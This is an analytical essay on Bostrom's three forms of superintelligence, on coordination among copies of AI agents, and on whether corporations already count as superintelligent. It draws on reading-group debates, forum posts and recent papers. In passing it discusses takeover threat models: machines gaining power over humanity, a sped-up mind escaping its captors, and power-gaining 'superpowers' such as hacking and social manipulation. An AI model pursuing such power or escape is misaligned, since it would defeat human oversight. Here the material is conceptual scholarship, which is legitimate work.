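# Cognitive superpowers and collective superintelligence: what Bostrom's definitions include

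## What superintelligence means and the three forms it can take

Superintelligence usually means an intellect that far outperforms humans at thinking in general, rather than at a single task such as chess. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence often take their definition from *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford when the book came out. Most of the book is about how quickly such an intellect might improve once someone had built it, what it could do, and how anyone could control it.

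Bostrom gives the core of the argument on one page of the preface (p. vii). Other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains. A modest advantage in general intelligence led humans to develop language, technology and complex social organisation, and the advantage grew because each generation built on the last. If people build machines that surpass human brains in general intelligence, those machines could become very powerful, and humanity's fate would depend on them much as the gorillas' fate now depends on humans. Bostrom had put the premise more bluntly in a short 2009 piece, also called *Superintelligence*: "Intelligence is a big deal." He also wrote there that brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops.

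The argument is thus that our brains gave us power over gorillas, so a machine more intelligent than we are could gain power over us. This follows only if the machine has more of whatever gave humans their position, and the human case is less simple than the comparison with gorillas suggests. A lone person in a forest has no power over a gorilla. People control whether gorillas survive through guns, chainsaws, governments and national parks, which took a great many people and a long history to produce. Bostrom knows this, and he treats the brain as the underlying cause. One can still ask how much of human dominance came from better individual brains and how much from having many of them, well organised. The answer affects what a "more intelligent" machine would need to have.

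### The general definition

Bostrom starts by tentatively defining a superintelligence as any intellect that far exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest" (p. 22). The chess program Deep Fritz does not qualify because it is clever only at chess. Bostrom uses qualified terms such as "engineering superintelligence" for systems that excel in a single field. He leaves open what the intellect runs on and whether it is conscious.

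Thirty pages later, Bostrom settles on the definition that the rest of the book uses, in which superintelligences are intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds" in "many very general cognitive domains" (p. 52). This is stricter than the earlier definition in comparing them with the best living minds instead of humans at large, but looser in requiring many general domains instead of virtually all. Bostrom does not say how many domains or how large a margin, and he concedes that the definition is "still quite vague".

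Bostrom divides the concept of superintelligence mainly because systems with very different strengths would all satisfy it. One machine might reason as an able professional does, in any field, but finish a year's work in a morning. Another might work at an ordinary human pace but see connections that no human has ever seen. Both might outperform the best human minds by a wide margin, and anyone who hoped to use one of them, or feared it, would want to know which kind it was. Bostrom therefore distinguishes three "bundles of intellectual super-capabilities" (p. 52), which he calls speed, collective and quality superintelligence. He adds that one could divide the concept in many other ways.

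Bostrom's 2014 concept of superintelligence, on which much of his argument depends, is considerably broader than his 1998 concept because it can include organisations as well as single minds. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. This could be a mind spread over a network of computers, but not a company or the scientific community. Bostrom argued that although these groups can do things no individual can, "they are not intellects", and they do worse than a single brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation. By 2014, he was using firms and academic communities as examples of collective intelligence, and a collective could count as superintelligent without being wise (pp. 54–55).

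### Speed superintelligence

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but "much faster" (p. 53), by which Bostrom means several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) faster. He adds in an endnote that a very fast system that could do everything a human can except dance a mazurka would still qualify, because he is interested in the core cognitive abilities with economic or strategic significance (p. 270).

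His example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular human brain that is detailed enough to think as that brain does. On fast hardware the simulation would run ahead of the original. At 10,000 times human speed it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At 1,000,000 times it could get through a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day, and the arithmetic roughly holds, since eight hours times a million is about 913 years. The outside world would seem almost frozen to such a mind. Bostrom imagines a friend dropping a teacup, which drifts toward the carpet for several hours while the mind running at 10,000 times speed orders a replacement, reads a couple of scientific papers and takes a nap. (A cup dropped from one metre lands in about 0.45 seconds, so the wait would be nearer an hour and a quarter. There would still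 be time for the nap.)

Bostrom expects a very fast mind to work mostly with digital objects and other fast minds, since everything else would keep it waiting. Distance would also cause delays (pp. 53–54). Light travels roughly a million times faster than a jet plane, so for a mind sped up a millionfold, crossing the globe at the speed of light would feel about as long as the flight feels to a passenger today. Fast minds that need to talk often might have to live in the same building. It is also not certain that a human-like mind could last through thousands of years of subjective time without going mad or falling into a rut (p. 271).

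Speed superintelligence is the clearest of the three forms, because Bostrom changes only the speed of a human intellect. But the faster mind keeps the limits of the mind it copies. The science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge had already made this point in *Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge called fast thinking "weak superhumanity" but still thought it dangerous, because a prisoner whose captors thought a million times more slowly would surely find a way to escape. "Strong superhumanity" would have to be more than a human-equivalent mind running faster. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog. If not, a mind can be more intelligent in some way that speed alone does not provide.

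### Collective superintelligence

Bostrom's second form, collective superintelligence, is a system "composed of a large number of smaller intellects" whose overall performance vastly exceeds "that of any current cognitive system" in many very general domains (p. 54). Ordinary collective intelligence is already common. His examples include firms, work teams, gossip networks, academic communities, countries and humankind as a whole, though he grants that one has to adopt "a somewhat abstract perspective" to see a gossip network as a system for solving intellectual problems. Nobody has met a mind that runs at 10,000 times normal speed, but we know a good deal about collective intelligence because nearly everybody has worked in a group and seen what groups are good and bad at.

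According to Bostrom, collectives are good at problems that people can break into parts, work on at the same time and check separately. Different engineers can build different components of a space shuttle, and a hamburger chain can open another restaurant with another staff. Scholars divide into disciplines and work on separate questions, which lets large numbers of people with different motives add to knowledge without having to understand one another's work. Adding members, getting better members or organising them better can raise a collective's intelligence (p. 54).

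Two endnotes narrow the definition of collective superintelligence (p. 271). The members must be intelligent agents in their own right, so one emulated brain running on thousands of processors is still one mind, and a speed superintelligence if it runs fast enough. When the members of a group individually become faster or cleverer, Bostrom mostly counts the gain under speed or quality. The number of minds and the way they work together distinguish the collective form. To illustrate the scale required, he imagines MegaEarth, a planet with a million times the population of the real one, and he sets the threshold relative to performance in the early twenty-first century (pp. 55–56).

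### Quality superintelligence

A quality superintelligence is a system "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter" (p. 56). This definition leaves "qualitatively" unexplained, and Bostrom calls the concept "somewhat murky". Nobody has experience of minds above the top of the human range, so he approaches the idea through two comparisons with minds below that level.

The first comparison is with other animals. Chimpanzees, dolphins and elephants have no complex structured language, make few or no tools, plan only a little way ahead and can barely reason abstractly. Raw computing power does not explain the difference between them and us, since elephant and whale brains probably have more of it than ours. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above us as we are above those animals (p. 57).

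The comparison works only if it separates the quality of a brain from the benefits of living in a large society with a long past. Bostrom gives two reasons for thinking it does. Small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers still show many of the distinctively human abilities, while ants in their large, orderly societies do not, and neither do chimpanzees or dolphins after intensive training by humans. The hunter-gatherer evidence is weaker because, as he admits in an endnote, an isolated band may use a language and tools that a much larger population created, and even a band that had always been alone would inherit what its ancestors worked out (p. 271). The trained chimpanzee is better evidence. It still cannot learn most of what its human teachers know, so something in the individual brain must matter a great deal. This doesn't show how much of the gap between a chimpanzee troop and a modern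 country comes from individual brains, and Bostrom himself says that our technological civilisation would be impossible without our massive advantage in collective intelligence (p. 57).

The second comparison is with people who lack one particular ability. Someone with congenital amusia cannot hum or recognise a simple tune but performs normally in most other respects. Some autistic people have striking difficulties with social cognition but function well in other areas. Bostrom infers that normal human talents require specialised brain circuits in addition to general processing power and general intelligence. If so, all humans may likewise lack certain talents, and a system that had them could do things of great strategic value with no more computing power than a human brain. He adds that humans would become superintelligent if we gained a new set of mental modules as useful as the ones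 behind language (p. 57).

That last argument depends on a mind being able to lack one ability and keep the rest. Anyone who accepts it should hesitate to speak of intelligence as a single quantity.

### How the three definitions differ

Bostrom defines the three forms of superintelligence in quite different ways. He defines speed superintelligence by its mechanism, as a system that does what a human intellect does, but faster. An engineer could check whether a system qualifies by timing it. But this would not show whether the system outperforms the best human minds at, say, theoretical physics, because the definition does not require the sped-up intellect to be brilliant. That claim needs a separate argument, as Vinge's example of a sped-up dog mind shows.

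Bostrom defines collective superintelligence by both its composition and its level of performance, so a huge group of minds that achieved little would not count as one. It is therefore trivially true that collective superintelligences would be very capable, and the open question is whether any real arrangement of minds could reach that level. His definition of quality superintelligence specifies neither a mechanism nor a composition. The comparison with chimpanzees conveys roughly how far such a mind must surpass ours, but not how to build or measure one.

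Katja Grace, then a research assistant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran a weekly online reading group on the book in the autumn of 2014. Her post on this chapter, *Superintelligence 5* (2014), compares the ways an intelligence can be better with the ways a baker can improve. A baker can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better cakes. Similarly, a system can become more intelligent by doing the same intelligent things faster or by doing things that are qualitatively more intelligent. Collective intelligence seemed "somewhat different" to Grace from the other two forms because it appeared to be a means of becoming faster or better, though she allowed that it might bring benefits she had not thought of.

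Her remark fits the wording of the definitions. "Composed of many smaller intellects" describes how a system is built, and the improvement has to show up in what the system does. One might object that her own baker can also improve by making more cakes, an option she drops when she turns to intelligence. Twenty bakers make twenty times as many cakes, although the first cake takes as long as ever, and an organisation that answers a million questions a day has gained something that neither "faster" nor "better" quite describes. But even if volume counts as a third way of being better, having many minds is still only a means to it, and it can fail, because the twenty bakers also need ovens, flour, and some agreement about who does what.

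### Bundling and separate bets

Suppose an investor calls a furniture company strong, meaning that it has skilled staff, plenty of capital and a secure market position, with contracts to supply most hotels in the region. This is *bundling*, which means treating several abilities or advantages as amounts of one quantity. It is often harmless. Good staff help win contracts, contracts bring in money, and an investor who only wants to know whether the company will survive a bad winter doesn't need to consider each advantage separately.

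Calling a company "strong" can mislead people when it loses one of its strengths but keeps the others. A rival may hire away its best carpenters and leave its capital untouched. Or the company may open a branch abroad, where its hotel contracts are worth nothing, and the word "strong" may lead an investor to assume wrongly that it will do well there too. The claims that the staff will stay, the money will last and the market position will carry over are *separate bets*, meaning empirical claims that are grouped together but could each turn out false while the others turn out true.

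Bostrom warns against rolling every desirable attribute into "one giant amorphous concept of mental functioning" (pp. 55–56). He wants to keep wisdom and goodness out of the concept of superintelligence. An organisation with a very large body of well-coordinated knowledge workers, able to run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, could be a collective superintelligence even if it neglected some danger to its own existence and collapsed. The same caution applies to the abilities he includes in the concept, but he is sometimes less careful about combining those. When he discusses how fast machines might improve, he puts a representative human adult and the combined intellectual capability of all humanity at different heights on a single scale (pp. 62–63). He does not believe that minds are so simple. In an endnote to a later drawing of cognitive ability, he explains that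 he uses one dimension "to keep the drawing simple" and that a profile in many dimensions would serve as well (p. 273). It is less clear that such a profile would serve as well in every argument that uses the word "intelligence".

People who write about AI still combine the three forms. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes the "powerful AI" that worries him as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, which is a claim about quality. He also lists operating much faster than humans, coordinating many copies, acting independently for long periods and using digital tools. He calls the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and Axios, in *Behind the Curtain* (2026), quotes him asking readers to imagine 50 million of them. An AI system could have a Nobel laureate's ability in most fields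 and still coordinate its copies badly, but combining these properties is reasonable for Amodei's purpose, which is to convey how dangerous they would be together.

In an online dispute from the same year, the participants used "superintelligence" in different senses. A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* (2026), argued that Amodei's conduct makes more sense if he does not share the poster's expectations. One commenter objected by quoting Bostrom's general definition and all three forms, arguing that a country of geniuses is plainly much smarter than a human being. The poster replied that "superintelligence" was a sloppy label for "a specific bundle of concepts and beliefs about the world", including the belief that a vastly superhuman mind could master advanced nanotechnology in less than a couple of decades. Another commenter quoted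 an interview in which Amodei speaks of diminishing returns to intelligence, because in biology one has to run experiments and get medicines through the regulators. Two people can therefore agree that a machine would be far smarter than anyone alive and disagree about how much the world would limit what it could do, a distinction that a quarrel over who "believes in superintelligence" obscures.

Later in the book, Bostrom adds a list of six "superpowers", including hacking and social manipulation, that could help a machine gain power. Some items on his two lists are abilities of a single mind, while others depend on numbers, organisation, resources or other people's compliance. When does treating them all as amounts of one thing called intelligence hide separate assumptions that each need their own evidence?

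## How coordination enters the definition of collective superintelligence

Bostrom lists a reliable lie detector among the inventions that could increase humanity's collective intelligence, along with prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts (pp. 48–49). A lie detector would not make anyone cleverer, but it belongs on the list because groups waste so much of what their members know. Employees hide bad news, departments compete for status, and projects drift from their purpose. In an endnote, Bostrom imagines an employer asking each worker at the end of the day whether she has stolen anything and whether she has worked as hard as she could. A firm with such a machine might get much more out of the same staff, which Bostrom would count as an increase in the firm's intelligence.

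Bostrom names three limits on a group's intelligence: the abilities of its members, the effort of passing information between them, and the distortions of organisational life (p. 48). Only the first concerns the quality of minds. The other two concern *coordination*, meaning whatever lets many agents work to a common end, including communication, division of labour, shared goals, rules and institutions. Most of the historical gains he credits to collective intelligence came from coordination or larger numbers of people. He ranks language as the most important, and also lists writing and printing, larger and denser populations, better ways of organising work, and a slow build-up of institutions.

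Counting all this as intelligence is reasonable if one only wants to know what a group can do. Suppose that two hospitals save the same share of their patients. One has brilliant surgeons and chaotic records, while the other has average surgeons who follow excellent checklists. A patient has no reason to care which is which. But an army that borrows one surgeon from each for a field hospital will care a great deal, and so will a government that wants ten more hospitals like them, since it can print checklists but not brilliant surgeons. (With software it might be the other way round, because a second copy of a brilliant program costs very little.)

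### MegaEarth

Bostrom uses a thought experiment about MegaEarth, a planet with a million times our population, to show how far numbers alone could go (p. 56). He gives its inhabitants the same communication and coordination technologies that we have. Earth had about 7 billion people when he wrote, so MegaEarth has 7 quadrillion. He supposes that a scientific genius on the level of Newton or Einstein arises at least once for every 10 billion people. MegaEarth would then have 700,000 such geniuses alive at the same time, along with vast numbers of people who are nearly as good. On the same assumption, Earth would have an average of 0.7 geniuses, and about half the time it would have none.

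Bostrom concludes that MegaEarth would produce new ideas and technologies very quickly, and that its civilisation would be a loosely integrated collective superintelligence. He notes in an endnote that a planet large enough for 7 quadrillion people would implode unless it were hollow or very light, and asks readers to set this aside (p. 271).

The question of how the geniuses would find one another is harder to set aside. If scientists on Earth publish a few million papers a year, scientists on MegaEarth publish a few trillion, and a physicist there reads no faster than a physicist here. Other people would have to sort the papers for her, and still others would have to check the sorting. People in ten thousand different cities might solve the same problem without hearing of each other. Having our institutions therefore wouldn't give MegaEarth our level of coordination, because those institutions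 would have to handle a million times as much work.

This probably doesn't ruin the example. Even if MegaEarth wasted 99% of its talent, it would still have 7,000 Einsteins to our one or none, and it is hard to believe that they would achieve nothing remarkable. The example makes it plausible that an enormous number of minds could compensate for mediocre organisation, but it doesn't show what a smaller number could do, such as a thousand times our population. Each additional mind may also contribute less as a group grows. In an endnote to the next chapter, Bostrom similarly concedes that although extra minds should at least help with tasks that divide easily, a group needs more than minimal coordination to get the full benefit (p. 273).

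Bostrom also thinks that if the inhabitants of MegaEarth kept improving how they work together, their civilisation might eventually become a single unified mind, and so a quality superintelligence (p. 56). For human beings this looks doubtful, for a reason he gives when he discusses brain implants. Each brain stores ideas in its own patterns, so thoughts cannot pass directly from one brain to another. People first have to break their thoughts down into shared symbols, which language already lets them do (p. 47). Communicating better in this way would still leave MegaEarth's 7 quadrillion people as separate minds. Minds that could exchange their contents directly might be able to merge, but that would depend much more on how the minds are built than on how many there are.

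### A threshold set in the early twenty-first century

Bostrom measures collective superintelligence against the early twenty-first century. By that standard, a 50% increase in the world's population would fall far short, as would a teaching method that let children finish a six-hour school day in four hours (p. 55). But the world's population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended with the last ice age, and he allows that on this basis alone people today could be approaching superintelligence relative to people then. He thinks that spoken language, and perhaps cities, writing and printing, may each have brought a gain so large that another like it would produce collective superintelligence now. He adds in an endnote that the Internet hasn't yet brought such a gain, but that the earlier inventions took centuries or millennia to have their full effect.

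Grace, who ran the online reading group on the book, objected that this is a different standard from the general definition of superintelligence, which compares a system with the best individual human minds rather than with everything that exists, including other collectives. A large industrial conglomerate might greatly outperform any single person at engineering, law, finance and medicine. It would satisfy the general definition but fail the collective one, because its competitors can do the same. Grace did not see how a concept that refers to different levels of ability for different kinds of system could matter much to the argument. If something special happens when an AI reaches a certain level of intelligence, one would at first expect something similar when an organisation reaches it.

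Another member of the group replied that Bostrom's real concern is a system separate from humanity that could outperform all of humanity and would have no rivals. Wal-Mart and South Korea can do far more than any living person, but they are unlikely to become invincible because other companies and countries exist. This reading describes most of the book well. It also changes what the threshold measures, because a lead over rivals depends on their ability as well as one's own. A system could gain such a lead without becoming more intelligent if its rivals collapsed.

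Grace answered that the usual argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which a system keeps getting better at improving itself, does not seem to depend on the system being software. Anyone who expects an explosion from a machine but not from Wal-Mart needs to explain the difference. She thought such explanations would be easy to find, and she is probably right, since Wal-Mart cannot rewrite its employees' brains or run them at a thousand times normal speed. But the argument then depends on those differences, and it is not enough that a machine is more intelligent than a person. *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, from the research group AI Impacts, includes the same problem among its open questions: if some organisations already have the features that could cause an explosion, should we expect a catastrophe from them, and if they don't, what sets them apart?

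The choice of standard would matter in practice. Suppose a company runs ten thousand AI agents, each about as capable as a good engineer, and together they can do the work of a large engineering firm. They might well be superintelligent by the general definition, because no individual could match them, but they would not be by the collective definition, because they would only match an existing kind of organization. A reader who hears only that someone has built a "superintelligence" cannot know which definition is meant.

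### What copying does for coordination

Bostrom lists "goal coordination" among the advantages digital minds get from being software (pp. 60–61). Large human groups are inefficient partly because their members never all want the same thing, and he expects this to continue unless drugs or genetic selection can make people docile on a large scale. He writes that a "copy clan", a group of identical or almost identical programs that share a goal, would avoid these problems.

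Bostrom later gives an example that shows how much might depend on coordination (p. 89). A hundred conspirators about to seize power have to worry about one another. If sixty of them can take over and shut out the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty might shut out the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five might shut out the other fifteen. Each conspirator therefore has a reason to uphold the existing rules. Bostrom argues that an AI that is a single unified agent would not have this problem. A copy clan would presumably come close to avoiding it, if its members really share a goal.

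Copying an agent does not guarantee that the copies will want the same outcome. If a happily married man were copied, both copies would love the same woman and would quarrel for that reason. Two identical programs that each want to finish *their own* task may likewise compete for the same computer. Copies want the same outcome only if they care about something outside themselves, such as how many cars a certain factory produces. Bostrom's description of a copy clan includes a common goal, so the clan has no conflicts over goals by definition. Somebody would still have to build programs with goals of the right kind, and those goals would have to persist as the copies had different experiences.

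Shared goals are also only one part of coordination. A rowing crew whose members all want to win can still lose because nobody is calling the stroke. The members of a group also need to know what the others know, divide the work, and catch one another's mistakes.

Copies start out with the same information but begin to diverge at once. Bostrom lists memory sharing, which would remedy this, as a separate advantage. He imagines a billion copies of a program that synchronise their databases so that each knows what any of them learned in the past hour (p. 61). This requires a standard format for memories, which he says the first brain emulations would lack. Something would also have to pick out the parts worth knowing, because a billion copies together live through about 114,000 years of experience in an hour.

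Factories face the same problem on a smaller scale. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, discussed it in a November 2025 talk, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*. Under Kaizen, a system Japanese manufacturers adopted after the Second World War, factory workers received carefully chosen information about the whole production process and used it to improve their own step. Weyl pointed out that nobody can teach every worker everything that goes into a car, so someone has to guess which information matters most. A copy clan could share information far more easily than Toyota can, but it would still have to make that guess.

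Copying a program doesn't divide the work among the copies. A thousand identical programs with the same list of jobs will tend to start on the same one until something distinguishes them. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, describe AI agents that can divide a complex task themselves by starting new copies, giving each a different subtask and recombining the results. An agent can do this managerial work well or badly, since it has to find good places to divide the problem, and some problems can't be divided well.

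A group of identical members is worse at catching mistakes than a varied one. Suppose a judge gets one case in ten wrong. Three such judges who make their mistakes independently and decide by majority vote will get 2.8% of cases wrong. Copies of one judge that always make the same mistakes will still get 10% wrong, no matter how many of them vote. Bostrom writes that collective superintelligence would be especially good at tasks that combine many perspectives and skills (p. 58). A clan of identical programs gains agreement but loses some of that variety.

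There is some evidence that a single AI model can produce a variety of viewpoints on its own. Evans and colleagues describe earlier research, by a team that included two of them, on models such as DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The models' written reasoning contained something like debates, with different viewpoints questioning and correcting one another. Nobody had trained the models to do this. When the researchers encouraged and amplified the debates, they found that the debates helped to explain why these models do better on hard problems. So a model can benefit from arguing with itself. But all the viewpoints in such a debate come from the same training, and if they share an error, the debate may never expose it. We would have to measure real teams of agents to learn how much they lose this way.

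### Whether firms and states are already superintelligent

If good organisation counts as intelligence, some organisations might already be superintelligent. Bostrom mentions in an endnote that one can regard firms, churches and other organisations as artificial agents, which take in information, draw conclusions and act. He calls them clearly powerful, though different from humans in their abilities and internal states. He cites the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012), who considers the risk of a robot takeover very small and thinks people have overlooked the artificial beings they already live with. Kuipers argues that corporations are intelligent agents in our society and that we need to work out what rights and responsibilities they should have.

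In the talk that the Harvard Gazette reported, Weyl said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, because corporations, democracies, religions and cultures all have capabilities that people lack on their own. He emphasised common knowledge, which is what everybody knows that everybody else knows. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", each person in the crowd can see that the emperor is naked, but nothing happens until a child laughs and they all realise that the others see it too. The crowd can then do something it could not do before, although nobody has learned anything new about the emperor.

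That is a good example of a gain from coordination alone, but it is less clearly a gain in what Bostrom means by intelligence. Weyl explained after the talk that he cares less about whether a system can complete a task as a human would than about whether it monitors its own functioning and responds to information according to an internal logic. A religion might meet that condition without being good at physics. Bostrom's definitions are about performance, so he and Weyl could agree on everything the Catholic Church can do and still disagree about whether it is superintelligent.

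Evans and colleagues, who all work with a research team at Google, make the most ambitious case. They expect the next intelligence explosion to come from billions of people and AI agents working together, rather than from the single giant mind many writers have imagined, because earlier explosions were also social. Language let knowledge accumulate across generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy then turned social intelligence into institutions that could plan over longer periods than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand the economic role of the system he worked in, and they conclude that the system was functionally more intelligent than he was.

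The scribe is a persuasive example of a person serving a system that he doesn't understand, but it fits awkwardly with the rest of their argument. They insist that intelligence has many dimensions and is not a single quantity that must be above or below the human level. The grain-accounting system was better at managing grain, but the scribe could hold a conversation and find his way home, so it is odd to rank the system above him. They also write that none of the earlier explosions was an upgrade to individual brains, yet they begin their list with primates, whose intelligence, they say, grew with the size of their social groups. For this they cite the psychologist Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis, according to which species that live in larger groups have evolved a larger neocortex. Group life may have caused that change, but it was still a change to individual brains.

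The opposing view is that people are taking a useful comparison too far. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in a BuzzFeed essay that the superintelligent AI Silicon Valley fears is really a picture of capitalism, which pursues profit as relentlessly as the imagined machine pursues its goal. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepts the similarity but denies that it makes the fear of AI absurd. People at Facebook know that offline friendships are valuable, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. A superintelligence might likewise understand human values and ignore them. Alexander compares Chiang's argument to one about fusion power plants, which would resemble stars. Nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion power plants and that we will never build any.

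Alexander's reply leaves open how capable firms are. *Corporations vs. superintelligences* addresses that question. It was published on Arbital, an online encyclopaedia that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligent AI, helped to found. The article distinguishes tasks that people can do in parallel from tasks that they cannot. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had wanted to win at the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little better than pick its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won an online chess match against a single team of tens of thousands of people.

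Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, makes the same distinction in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*. SpaceX is better at designing rockets than any person, so it is superhuman in that domain, as a calculator is in arithmetic. When he made the video, humans still played the computer game StarCraft better than AI systems did, and a corporation could do about as well as the best players because it could hire them.

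Later results in both games complicate this. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, four games to one. Three years later, another DeepMind program reached the top league of StarCraft II. Nobody at DeepMind could have beaten Lee, so the company got far above the level of its best Go player by working for years on a machine that plays for it. One can count this as a success for the organisation or for the machine. Either way, a group may be very good at building something that does a task well, even if the group itself does that task badly.

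Arbital also argues that companies are often worse at strategy than their cleverest employees, and that nobody knows how to combine many people's strategic judgement into something better than the best individual's judgement. Companies do not think faster than their staff. They show little interest in improving how they think, and very few use internal prediction markets, perhaps because the forecasts would embarrass overconfident managers.

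Some of these points do not disqualify a firm by Bostrom's definition, which does not require wisdom. Bad strategy would not rule out General Motors if the company were good enough at everything else. It falls short of the definition's threshold because it does not vastly outperform all other collectives. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* reaches much the same conclusion. Of Bostrom's three forms, corporations come closest to collective superintelligence, but he reserves that term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than present human groups.

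The two sides agree on most of the facts. Firms and states can do some things that no individual can, but at other things they are no better than their best member. The two sides disagree about which of these facts matters for predicting what machines will do. The Arbital article lists several ways in which a dangerous AI could differ from a company. It might improve its own algorithms, think much faster in sequence, solve a problem inside one very large mind without having to talk it over, or run perfectly cooperative copies of itself. Any of these could happen without the others. For example, an AI might think very fast but be unable to improve its algorithms much. The claim about perfectly cooperative copies also makes the same assumptions as the copy clan. If all four possibilities come true, the comparison with companies will be nearly useless. If only the copying does, and it works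 imperfectly, a large group of AI agents may closely resemble a company, with much lower wage costs but some of the same problems.

### How humans came to dominate other species

The comparison with gorillas at the start of Bostrom's book depends on a view of how humans became so powerful, which he explains in two ways. In the chapters on collective intelligence, he attributes enormous gains to language, writing and population growth. He cites research suggesting that a rise in population density set off the Upper Palaeolithic Revolution, a burst of new tools and art tens of thousands of years ago (p. 271). In the chapter on superpowers, he says humans are so powerful mainly because our brains have "a slightly expanded set of faculties" compared with those of other animals (p. 91). These faculties let us pass on culture more efficiently, and we have accumulated enough knowledge for space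 flight and hydrogen bombs.

The two accounts are compatible, because better brains made culture possible and culture made people powerful. But the cause that starts a process may have little effect on how far the process goes. Lighting a forest fire with ten matches instead of one, for example, doesn't make it ten times as large. If brains mattered mainly because they allowed culture to start accumulating, we can learn little from the human case about what a second improvement in brains would do once accumulation was under way.

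Much of the growth in human power happened without better brains. Bostrom quotes the economist Robin Hanson's estimates of how long the world economy took to double in size (p. 2). It took 909 years in farming societies and takes 6.3 years in the industrial era, which is about 144 times faster. Industrial societies had steam engines, banks, patents, printed books and many more people to trade with. Bostrom's definition counts these as gains in collective intelligence, so he can still say that intelligence produced the growth. But "intelligence" then no longer refers to the brain, as it did in the comparison with gorillas.

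Grace raised a related doubt when the reading group reached this chapter. She asked why, even if the important change did take place in the brain, we should suppose it was an increase in *general* intelligence, when it might have been an improvement in storing and communicating information. On that view, a machine that reasoned brilliantly but did not share its discoveries would lack what made humans powerful. This is not altogether reassuring, because storing and copying information is what computers do best. If Grace's suggestion is right, memory sharing could matter more than a high score on any test of reasoning.

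Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, challenged the premise with a different argument in his review of the book, *Ethical Guidelines for a Superintelligence* (2015). Bostrom emphasises that a fairly small increase in the size and complexity of the brain led to an enormous gain in human power. Davis points out that the much larger increase earlier in animal evolution brought no comparable gain. Elephants have much bigger brains than mice but do not rule over them. Perhaps a superintelligent machine would likewise not rule over us.

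Bostrom credits human achievements to specific features of our brains rather than their size, which helps explain why elephants never took over despite their larger brains. But it also weakens the case for expecting a more intelligent machine to be powerful, because it means that some improvements in a brain bring great power and others bring hardly any. We would need to know which feature was decisive in humans to tell which kind of improvement a more intelligent machine would have.

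An experiment with apes and small children offers some evidence about that. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. They chose that age because the children had not yet learned to read or gone to school. Some tests concerned the physical world, such as finding a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger, or working out which tool would reach an object. Others were social, such as learning a solution by watching somebody, or understanding what a person was trying to do.

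The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% of the physical tests right, and the orangutans got 59%. In the social tests, the children scored about 74%, the chimpanzees 36% and the orangutans 33%. Greater general intelligence should have put the children ahead in both. The researchers concluded that humans have evolved a special ability to learn from and communicate with others, which gives children access to all the knowledge in their culture.

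The result supports Grace's suggestion but doesn't prove it. The experimenters were human, so only the children were learning from their own species, which may have widened the gap in the social tests. People also keep developing for many years after the age of two. Adults are much better than chimpanzees at physical problems too, and the experiment can't show how much of that comes from schooling and how much from a brain that matures later.

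Herrmann and colleagues' results are consistent with Bostrom's evidence from trained chimpanzees and isolated bands of hunter-gatherers. A chimpanzee that is bad at learning from others will get little from a good teacher, and hunter-gatherers in a small band can still learn from their parents. Bostrom is surely right that something in the human brain made the difference, and the experiment suggests that it may have been an ability to benefit from other minds. If so, what looks like the clearest case of individual intelligence was partly an aptitude for collective intelligence.

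An AI does not have to acquire its culture slowly, as our ancestors did. Evans and colleagues point out that large language models learn from the accumulated record of human writing, so a new model starts with much of what humanity took thousands of years to work out. No early human had such an advantage. But when humans overtook the gorillas, they were the only species whose knowledge built up on a large scale from one generation to the next. A machine would face billions of people who have the same libraries, as well as laboratories, courts and armies.

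## Whether speed, numbers and quality can replace one another

If a large group of ordinary minds could do whatever one brilliant mind can do, it would hardly matter which of the two had made humans powerful. Bostrom thinks something like this equivalence holds in the long run. He opens his chapter on speed, collective and quality superintelligence by promising to argue that the three forms are "in a practically relevant sense, equivalent" (p. 52). He gives the argument six pages later, in only a few lines.

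### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom distinguishes a system's *direct reach*, which is what it can do with the abilities it has now, from its *indirect reach*, which is what it could eventually do after building the abilities it lacks. A carpenter without a ladder cannot mend a roof yet, but mending it is within her indirect reach because she can make a ladder.

Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence of any form could in time develop the technology to create the other two (p. 58). A very fast mind could work out how to build a cleverer one, and so could an enormous research community. A very clever mind could design faster computers and run copies of itself on them. So if only a very clever mind could solve some problem, a mind that is merely fast could still get it solved by building a clever one. Bostrom concludes that the three forms have equal indirect reach.

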